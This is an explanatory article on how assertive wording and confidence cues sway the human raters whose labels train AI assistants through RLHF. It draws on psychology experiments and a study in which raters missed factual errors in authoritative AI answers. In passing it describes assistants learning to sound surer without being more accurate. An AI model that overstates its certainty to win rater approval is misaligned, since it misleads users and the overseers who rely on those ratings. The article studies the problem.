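# How Confidence and Tone Sway the People Who Rate AI Answers

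## What a rater does and what a preference label records

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies pay raters to say which of an AI assistant's answers are better, then train the assistant to produce more answers like the ones the raters chose. The method is useful for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. It also passes on the raters' mistakes. A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is correct may go by which one sounds surer, or by what colleagues seem to think, and that choice enters the training data in the same form as any other.

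Suppose a user asks who was the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature. One answer is "I am not sure, but I think it was Selma Lagerlöf, in 1909." Another is "The first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature was the Italian novelist Grazia Deledda, in 1926." Lagerlöf is correct; Deledda was the second woman to win. The correct answer opens with a hedge, a phrase that signals uncertainty. The wrong answer is high in assertiveness, which is how sure an answer's wording sounds, whatever its content.

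Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described how one large group of raters, the contractors who judge ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, do their work. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Under one of their guides, replies should give accurate and helpful assistance in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A rater who applies that guide to the Nobel pair can see at a glance that the Deledda answer has the cleaner sentence. To judge accuracy, the rater has to know the history of the prize, look it up, or guess, and a rater who guesses has little to go on except the hedge.

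Say the rater guesses, and picks Deledda. The result is a preference label: a record of which of two answers a rater judged better.

Some rating screens also record how strongly the rater prefers the winning answer. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, gives the example of an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude, which ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Other scales have five points and a neutral middle. Almost everyone reduces these grades to a winner and a loser before training. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a dataset typically includes the prompt, the candidate answers and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. It usually omits the rater's circumstances,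 such as time on task, workload and breaks. Researchers therefore can't tell from a label whether the rater checked the list of laureates or liked the firmer sentence.

Raters may also not be firmly committed to their choices. Psychologists use the term *choice blindness* for when people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied the idea to RLHF and found that raters did not detect swapped preferences. Reward models, the next stage in the process, absorbed the resulting instability with no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics.

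### From the label to the trained assistant

Before any rating, a company trains a language model on a very large body of text and then tunes it on examples of good answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next steps. Raters rank different answers to the same prompt. If several raters judged the same answers, the company combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. It then uses the results to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as raters would, so that preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones (a later section gives the formula). Finally, the company trains the assistant to produce answers that score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on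 the labels.

In this basic form, nobody after the rater checks who won the prize in 1909. The Deledda label pushes the reward model towards a higher score for that answer and for whatever features it shares with other winners. One label has very little effect. But the reward model must combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into a single number, as Lambert points out. If assertive answers win more often than their quality warrants across many thousands of pairs, that number can come to include a bonus for assertiveness. Such a bonus is a reward tilt, which means extra score for a feature, apart from quality. The assistant can then score higher by sounding surer, without being right more often.

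### Better, accurate, sure

A company could ask the rater of the Nobel pair three questions. Asking which answer is better produces a preference label, asking whether each answer is factually right produces an accuracy judgement, and asking how sure the rater is, in words or as a number, produces a stated confidence. An honest rater might say that the Deledda answer reads better, and that it is probably correct, though they are only slightly more than 50% sure of its accuracy. An ordinary preference dataset keeps only the preference for the Deledda answer. A graded scale doesn't record confidence either, because "much better" describes the size of a preference, and a rater can be quite certain that one answer is slightly better.

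Coyne explains why the wording of the request matters. With a question like "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", the rater is a source of evidence about a fact, so it makes sense to choose raters for their knowledge. Asking which answer the rater prefers can be more like a vote, with raters standing in for the public, and there may be no independent fact to get wrong. Coyne's third possibility is that raters extend the designers' own judgements to new cases. "Which is better?" mixes these roles. A rater can correctly report enjoying a plain, firm sentence, but it is a mistake to read that preference as evidence that Deledda won first.

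Coyne advises splitting the rating task into separate dimensions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface that does roughly this. Raters receive reference notes along with the query, score each answer by itself for factual grounding, safety and format, and only then compare the answers side by side. If the notes contained the list of laureates, the Deledda answer would score badly on grounding before anyone compared its style with the other's. However, the task takes longer this way. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, found the same trade-off across the field, with feedback in simple formats being easier to collect but carrying less information.

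Asking raters how confident they are helps only if their answers are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Here are invented results for two raters, Ana and Ben, who each made 300 accuracy judgements.

| Stated confidence | Judgements by each rater | Ana's correct judgements | Ben's correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 58 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 66 |
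| 95% | 100 | 95 | 71 |

Ana's calibration is perfect. Ben is overconfident, by 2 points at his lowest stated confidence and by 24 at his highest. His confidence is still somewhat informative, since he is right more often when he claims to be surer, but when he says he is 95% sure, he is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The same test applies to an assistant that attaches a percentage to its answers, but it requires many answers. Hedging before giving Lagerlöf's name, which was correct, does not by itself show poor calibration, because a speaker who says "I am not sure" should be right some of the time.

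### When a change of mind is warranted

Susceptibility is how much a cue shifts a judgement when the cue carries no new evidence about correctness. We can measure it by varying the cue and holding everything else constant. Suppose we randomly split 200 raters who don't know the history of the prize into two groups of 100. Both groups see the hedged Lagerlöf answer. The first group also sees the Deledda answer with a matching hedge, and 45 people choose it. The second group instead sees the firm version of the Deledda answer, and 60 choose it. These raters' susceptibility to firm wording is 15 percentage points.

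A single label can't show whether the wording swayed the rater, because nobody knows what the same rater would have chosen had the wording been different. A rater who is swayed can also still be right. If the Lagerlöf answer were the firm one, an equal pull toward firmness would produce more correct labels, but only because of how the answer was worded.

Many changes of mind are sound. A rater might find a new source, such as the list of laureates, and switch to Lagerlöf. A rater might also spot an error, for instance if a longer version of the Deledda answer mentioned an earlier woman laureate. Both have a warrant for switching. A rater has no warrant for switching because someone rewrote the same claim in a firmer tone or because a colleague frowned at the screen. The frown is an example of social pressure, which is influence from other people's opinions, approval or authority rather than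 from their evidence.

Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to separate a cue from evidence. The colleague may be frowning because she looked the prize up yesterday, so her frown conveys real evidence, though poorly. If a speaker is firm only when right, listeners have a decent reason to attend to tone. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the cue at random, so that firm wording appears equally often in right and wrong answers and carries no information about whether an answer is right.

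### Noise, bias and agreement

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with tone, such as misreading a question or clicking the wrong button. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose, and who doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too. That is a fair guess for the random choices. They are random label noise, meaning errors with no common direction, which tend to cancel as labels are added. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority vote of 11 raters is right about 92% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is almost always right.

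Systematic bias pushes labels in one direction, so collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose firm wording leaves each rater with a 60% chance of choosing Deledda, the wrong answer. A majority of 11 raters then picks her about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, so adding raters makes the wrong answer look more secure.

The raters in that example never spoke to one another, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging doesn't remove a shift that pushes many judgements in the same direction, even when raters are independent. Errors that raters share because they work under the same conditions also reduce the information in the labels, so a thousand such labels hold less information than a thousand separate opinions. The paper offers stress during labelling as a hypothesis to test, but its point about averaging applies to any shared bias.

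*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and ran in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These judgements were about harm, so the figure doesn't measure how far tone sways raters, but the finding makes it harder to assume that errors in a set of labels will cancel out.

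Companies often check labels by measuring how far raters agree. This measures reliability (whether raters give the same answer) but not validity (whether the answer is right). If ten raters all choose Deledda, their labels are perfectly reliable and all wrong. Coyne describes another common check, which compares raters' labels with "gold" labels that the designers wrote themselves. That catches the Deledda error only if the designers looked up the prize. A check based on agreement can even make the labels less accurate, because a company that drops raters for too many unexpected answers might drop the one who found the list. On questions of taste, low agreement is not a sign of failure, because raters who represent a varied public ought to disagree.

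### How companies organise the work today

Contractors do most of this work. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand of them, some of whom review the work of the others, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Mercor, which supplies such workers, reports about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI. Laboratories normally don't publish the instructions that define a good answer, so, as Lambert notes, outsiders cannot check whether a finished model matches what its raters were told to reward.

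Pay varies widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report that the Communications Workers of America, a US trade union, helped produce, found a median wage of $15 an hour, drawing on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate at $50 in December 2026. The figures measure different things, because the survey was small and recorded what workers earned, while the job board lists what platforms offer, including to doctors and lawyers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that even for the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically offered US residents more than four times the rate of the worst.

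In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker told CWA about checking facts all day with five minutes per task. Five minutes is enough to look up a Nobel laureate, but another worker reported having the same time to read, grade and comment on an essay-length answer.

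Projects also differ in what knowledge raters can draw on. Some interfaces supply reference notes. Cox reports that OpenAI's reviewers may not use AI tools, including Grammarly and AI translation. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024, according to CWA, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. In a statement reprinted by Android Authority, a Google spokesperson responded that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help measure how well Google's systems work but do not directly change its algorithms. Bias in such ratings would mislead the company about which version of a system is better, even if no model were trained on them.

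The work is also moving away from simple comparisons. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on raters' scores had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical use. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to see whether it works. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars to professionals who write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer in their field must contain, and a single task can take hours. Where a computer can check the result, no rater is needed. Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where a company can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the pair automatically, so tone cannot sway the label.

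For everything else, companies increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that takes the place of a human rater. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, combines human and automatic scoring. Legal annotators wrote the rubrics. Fixed rules scored the tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting a sentence, and a commercial language model scored the rest against the rubrics. A person then reviewed each pair, and the researchers kept only those on which the person and the automatic score agreed. That filter removes much of the noise, but it lets through any error that the person and the model share. If a rubric names Lagerlöf as the correct answer, the Deledda answer would score low however firm its wording. But if the rubric asks only for a clear and helpful reply, an LLM judge would be in much the same position as the hurried rater. In the experiments of *Aligning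 to Illusions*, LLM judges relied on superficial cues.

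## Why people take confidence as a sign of accuracy

A rater who is short of time and judges by tone may be following a rule that works well elsewhere. People tend to state an answer plainly when they know it and hedge when they are guessing, so a firm voice is usually some evidence that the speaker is right. That evidence is weaker the more often the same speaker sounds firm when wrong.

Suppose a speaker sounds confident in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A confident tone is then twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones. This figure of 2 is the tone's likelihood ratio, and a listener can use it to update a belief:

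odds after hearing the tone = odds before × (chance of that tone if right ÷ chance of that tone if wrong)

Suppose a speaker hedges 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and sounds confident the rest of the time. A confident tone is then twice as common with right answers (80%) as with wrong ones (40%). A listener who starts out 50% sure that an answer is right should therefore become 67% sure on hearing a confident tone, and 25% sure on hearing a hedge.

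Now suppose the speaker learns that people respond well to confidence, and begins to sound confident in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The ratio falls to about 1.06, so a confident tone should raise a 50% belief only to about 51%. A listener who still moves to 67% out of habit is now about 15 points too sure. The speaker now hedges rarely, in 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but a hedge keeps much of its value as evidence and should still lower the listener's belief from 50% to 33%.

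A listener can't detect the speaker's change of habit from a single confident answer without a record of past answers and which of them were right. Psychologists call a setting "wicked" when feedback is noisy, late or hard to get, and Gruning and Krueger argue that confidence does not indicate accuracy in such settings. Rating AI answers can easily be a wicked setting, since a rater who guesses who won the Nobel Prize and moves on to the next task may never learn the answer.

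### The confidence heuristic and the calibration hypothesis

The *confidence heuristic* is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The name comes from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), which reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the overconfident adviser always leaned the same way as the moderate one but claimed 15 points more confidence, for instance 80% instead of 65%. Both therefore predicted the direction correctly in the same number of cases, 18 out of 24.

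The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made, although the true numbers were equal. Price and Stone acknowledged that the students may instead have liked extreme judgements because they were easier to tell apart. "80%" looks like a better call than "65%" when a stock goes up, which happened three times out of four.

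Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues proposed a rival account, the *calibration hypothesis*, in which listeners care whether a speaker's confidence has matched the facts. They tested it on mock jurors in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and either made no error or gave the wrong time for a thief's exit from the victim's room. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did. An unsure prosecution witness who had made the error was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a certain witness who had made none.

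In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first they sided with the confident witness, but they switched to the unsure one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Both witnesses now had the same record of errors and differed only in how sure they had been. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident that neither confidence nor accuracy explains credibility by itself, and that jurors consider whether a witness had good grounds for being sure.

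Judging whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy seems harder than noticing tone or counting errors. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both a speaker's confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

Both accounts predict that a confident speaker with no known record has an advantage over a less confident one. In Tenney's dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (2011), people presume that speakers are good judges of what they know until they see evidence against it. The accounts differ on what happens once a listener can see how accurate the speaker has been.

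### When checking costs something

Sah and colleagues tried to find out when each account holds by having people guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, participants divided 100% among 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds, according to how likely they thought each band was. An adviser then named one band and said how confident they were in it, and participants could revise their percentages. The researchers told participants that the advisers had seen full-body pictures, which gave participants good reason to listen. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

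Because the advisers were fictional, the researchers could set their confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the right band and inaccurate advisers always missed, by two to four bands. Each participant had the same adviser throughout. The researchers measured how far the advice moved people:

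persuasiveness = distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the advice

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears an adviser say 180 and settles on 171 has moved 21 of the 30 pounds toward the advice, a score of 0.7. A score of 1 means adopting the advice completely. Participants also rated how competent, trustworthy and reliable their adviser was, and these ratings gave a separate credibility score.

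In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, learned the true weight after each of the first five estimates. They moved 0.84 of the way toward the estimates of accurate advisers and 0.54 of the way toward those of inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence had no detectable effect on how far they moved. But they rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), and as less credible when the advisers were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). These results fit the calibration hypothesis well, since people who had clear feedback gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

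The second study had 377 participants and changed the feedback. After each photograph, one group learned for free how close the adviser had been. Another group never found out. A third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could win at most two tickets on each photograph. The persuasiveness scores were as follows.

| Feedback | Confident advisers | Unconfident advisers | Accurate advisers | Inaccurate advisers |
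|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

When feedback was free, advisers' accuracy affected how far people followed them, and the small gap between confident and unconfident advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, confidence mattered instead, and people moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's estimate whether or not it was accurate.

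Participants were more cautious in rating advisers than in following their advice. They rated confident, accurate advisers 4.41 for credibility when they could see how accurate the advisers were and only 3.54 when they could not, yet the advice moved them about equally far in both cases (0.84 and 0.89). Asking raters whether they trust a firmly worded AI answer might likewise understate how much it sways them.

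When feedback had a price, 44% of participants bought it at least once. Out of five chances, those with an unconfident adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser. The adviser's actual accuracy had no effect on purchases. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers scored 0.83 for persuasiveness and unconfident ones 0.42, while among buyers the scores were 0.67 and 0.68. Because people chose whether to buy, the buyers may already have been more careful, but the free-feedback group, to which participants were randomly assigned, showed a similar pattern.

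Buying less feedback on a confident adviser makes sense if you take the confidence at face value. If an adviser who says "95%" is right 95% of the time, a check will find an error only one time in twenty and is hardly worth a ticket. But participants had no way other than feedback to learn whether the adviser was that accurate. Overconfident advisers benefited both because people followed them more and because people looked less often for the evidence that would have exposed them.

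A rater with five minutes for a task faces a similar choice. Looking up a list of laureates takes time, and a confident answer gives the rater little reason to do it. The hedge in the Nobel pair might help, since a rater who doubts that answer and looks up Lagerlöf will also find Deledda's date. If both answers sounded certain, the rater wouldn't have that reason to check.

The weight task differs from rating AI answers in some respects. Participants got feedback after giving a final estimate, so it could only help them judge the adviser on later photographs. A rater can look something up before choosing, which makes checking more useful. But participants could track one adviser's accuracy over several rounds, which is difficult for a rater who doesn't know which model wrote each answer. The advisers also stated their confidence as numbers, such as "95%", which are more precise than firm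 wording.

Price and Stone's students kept preferring the overconfident adviser even though they saw how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues point out that these students made no estimates of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The gap between the stock advisers was also only 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight task. People may not notice mild overconfidence, in which case it would give a speaker influence at little risk.

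### How overconfidence survives exposure

Even a visible failure does not always harm a confident speaker much. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a paid task from two men who had already done a practice round. Half the participants read that one man was confident he had beaten the vast majority, while the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other participants watched short videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward and spoke softly.

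At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident man. After the researchers revealed that both men had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious man, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. A second experiment with a different task gave nearly the same result. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, because a bad score contradicts a man's claim that he did brilliantly but not his relaxed posture. When they clearly tied the confident manner to a claim that could turn out false, the manner became a disadvantage too.

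Errors in assertive writing are easier to catch when the claim is specific. A reader who checks the answer "Grazia Deledda, in 1926" against a list of laureates will see that it is wrong, and should then trust its author less. A vague answer in the same firm tone would be much harder to disprove.

Listeners who know a speaker's record still have to use it to correct for how confident the speaker sounds. Of the two invented raters in the earlier table, Ana was right 80% of the time when she was 80% sure, and Ben was right 71% of the time when he was 95% sure. If they disagree at those levels of confidence, Ana is the better bet, although Ben sounds surer. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people make this correction. Their 60 participants watched two fictitious advisers look for an alien in 120 pairs of pictures, and saw each adviser's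 confidence and then the right answer. The participants then placed 60 bets on pairs they could not see, relying only on the advisers, who always disagreed.

The participants' choices did not follow the corrected confidence as the researchers had predicted. But participants didn't take confidence entirely at face value either, because more confident advisers had more influence only if they were also well calibrated. Participants' confidence in a bet rose with the confidence of the adviser they had followed, but they ignored how sure the rejected adviser had been of the opposite answer.

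### Trusting whoever agrees

People who never learn the right answers can still compare a speaker's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show why this can work. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the listener is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

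chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The difference is small, but a listener could notice it over many questions, particularly by giving more weight to the ones they felt sure about.

In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. A recorded adviser then said "I'm sure" or "I think" it was the left or the right, and the participant could revise their answer. Four advisers took turns over several hundred rounds. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and in each pair, one adviser was always correct when saying "I'm sure", while the other was no more likely to be correct than when saying "I think". Even the half of participants who got no feedback on individual rounds revised their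 answers more towards the accurate advisers and those whose "I'm sure" was reliable, though they also revised more whenever any adviser sounded sure. People in the weight task who got no feedback didn't distinguish between advisers in this way, perhaps because they had only five photographs to learn from.

Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy when listener and adviser make the same mistakes. The second experiment, with another 46 people, created this situation by making each adviser's answers depend on whether the participant had been right. One adviser agreed with the participant 80% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, and for another these figures were reversed. Participants without feedback said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did affect their revised answers somewhat, but agreement affected them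 more. Participants with feedback could hear when they had been wrong, but they still placed some extra trust in advisers who agreed with them.

The agreeable but inaccurate adviser agreed with about 79% of participants' correct judgements and 83% of their incorrect ones, so participants should have become slightly less sure of a judgement when this adviser agreed with it.

A rater who vaguely and wrongly remembers Deledda as the first woman to win could be in this position if an assertive answer confirms the memory. This need not be rare, since language models learn from text in which people repeat common misconceptions and will sometimes make the same errors as the rater.

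### When people prefer uncertainty

People do not always prefer the adviser who sounds surest. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants made forecasts with the help of an adviser. In examples quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants thought less of advisers who said "I am not sure" before picking the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team, than of those who simply said the Cubs would win. But advisers who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, or called them "more likely" to win, did at least as well as those who predicted a win outright. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most picked the one who gave uncertain advice.

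The exception was "probably", which participants disliked from an otherwise confident adviser. According to INSEAD Knowledge, people also preferred figures such as 73% or 85% to figures close to 50%, which are less informative.

People seem to mark down speakers who say they don't know, but accept speakers who say the matter itself is uncertain. The hedge before Lagerlöf's name is an admission of ignorance, the kind people seem to mark down. A response that called Lagerlöf the most likely answer and gave a probability might put off fewer raters while admitting just as much doubt.

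People may be less willing to accept uncertainty about a question of fact, because nobody can know the result of a ball game in advance but a good source ought to know who won a prize. In slides for a talk on expert forecasts, Rude (2023) predicted that people would find a single figure more credible than a range when the answer is knowable, and a range more credible when the answer depends on chance. If that is right, people will tolerate less uncertainty in a factual answer than studies of sport suggest.

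The 2018 studies mostly measured opinions of advisers. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 more studies that tested whether people act on uncertain advice, with 17,615 participants and bonuses for accuracy. In most of them, people forecast the scores of upcoming games, saw a statistical model's forecast, and decided which of the two to submit. Some saw only the model's best guess, for example that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In all but one of the studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

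Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why people follow advice that includes a range. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may be more believable, and a range shows people whose own guess falls outside it that they may be badly off. In the second case the range carried real information, so following it was not susceptibility in the strict sense. The ranges were also reasonable, since they came from past data, betting odds and similar sources. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post by one of the researchers behind a study of climate predictions, offers some support from another field. It reports that stating some uncertainty can make scientists more credible, within limits.

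These results conflict less with the weight task than they first appear to. The unconfident advisers in that task gave a narrow range and said they were about 30% sure of it. The statistical models gave a wide range and a probability of 75% or more that the result would fall inside it. People may respond well to a confident but imprecise claim and still discount a precise claim from someone who doubts it.

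Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the confidence heuristic predicts. People with high scores tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident advisers more expert. The pattern appeared in forecasts about finance, sport and product performance. It may not extend to everyone who enjoys thinking. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed mental effort more seemed, if anything, to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

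Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several forecasts seemed more expert when their confidence varied. An adviser could even seem more expert by being less confident on average, provided their confidence varied more. This cue is sensible because someone who is equally sure of everything is probably not telling easy questions from hard ones. But an adviser could vary the tone at random and get the same benefit.

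If raters divide in the same way, firm wording would attract some and put others off, and its net effect on a set of labels would depend on who did the labelling. However, the reflective participants stopped distrusting high confidence when the situation suggested that certainty was possible. The winner of a prize in 1909 can be known for certain, so even a reflective rater might not distrust a firm answer about it.

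## How assertive wording changes ratings of AI answers

The advisers in those studies were mostly people, and their confidence was often given as a number. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early direct test of how the wording of AI answers affects how people rate them.

The researchers first examined what a single quality score captures. They collected 900 responses to three kinds of request: news articles to summarise, product descriptions to write and how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were human-written references. One group of paid online raters checked each response for ten possible errors, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers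 then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistency, which here means misreporting something in the user's request, lowered it much less.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same models had written for a different prompt. These were off topic, but there was no reason to expect more false statements in them than in the others. Raters correctly marked them down for relevance but also reported more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression early on, which then affects how they judge individual errors. If so, a good impression might lead raters to miss factual errors.

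### Cautious and authoritative answers

The researchers varied the tone by giving the models an instruction that the raters never saw. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" manner. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Five models produced a total of 1,500 answers. One group of raters marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third scored how assertive and complex the language was. Because changing the tone might also change how often a model was wrong, the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error.

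These are the shares of answers in which the raters and the authors found errors, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

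Raters reported far fewer factual errors than the authors did, whatever the tone. Tone also led them to report about three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, while the authors found about half as many. A company that relied on these raters would conclude that the cautious answers were the least accurate of the three sets, but they were the most accurate by the authors' count.

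The raters' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they weren't supposed to go by tone. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Time spent checking lowered their hourly pay, much as people in Sah and colleagues' weight task had to pay for feedback.

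The effort of looking things up can't be the whole explanation, though. Raters could spot inconsistency without an outside source because the prompt included the article or product details. Yet they reported it about half as often in authoritative answers as at baseline, while the authors found slightly more of it. Repetition is even easier to see, but raters reported it in 1.2% of authoritative answers, while the authors found it in 10.5%. An assured tone may make people read less closely as well as check less.

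Complex language made little difference to how often raters reported factual errors (4.4%, compared with 5.1% for simple language), although Hosking and colleagues had also expected it to make a text seem more credible. So the effect of the authoritative instruction probably didn't come only from sounding educated.

Assertive answers also got higher quality scores overall, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). That figure probably overstates the effect of tone. A good answer may sound assertive because it is good, and raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", which encourages high assertiveness scores for any convincing answer. The effect of the hidden instructions is more direct evidence. The authoritative instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest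 scores.

At the same level of quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded less so. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness more than quality. The comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause, because the two models also differed in other ways, including size and training data, but it does show that an answer can score well without sounding especially sure. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

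### What else changed with the tone

Telling a model to sound unsure can change the content of its answer as well as the tone. One prompt asked how to make sloe gin, a liqueur flavoured with berries. Command gave a recipe when instructed to sound authoritative. When instructed to sound cautious, it responded that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably prefer the first answer because it answered the question, regardless of its tone.

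Across the whole experiment, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The table leaves out refusals, which removes the most obvious difference. But the models probably refused some kinds of question more than others, so the remaining cautious answers may not be comparable with the rest. Those cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

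The authors checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five instructions, and fewer after removing refusals. The percentages for factual errors correspond to roughly 12 wrong answers at baseline, 14 with the authoritative instruction and 6 with the cautious one. Differences of that size could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that assertive answers were less accurate. The conclusion that tone misled the raters holds as long as the authoritative answers were not far more accurate than the cautious ones, and nothing in the authors' checks suggests that they were. However, the authors knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

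The models are also old. Today's assistants make fewer crude mistakes, so raters have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot without a careful check.

### Sure, somewhat sure and not sure

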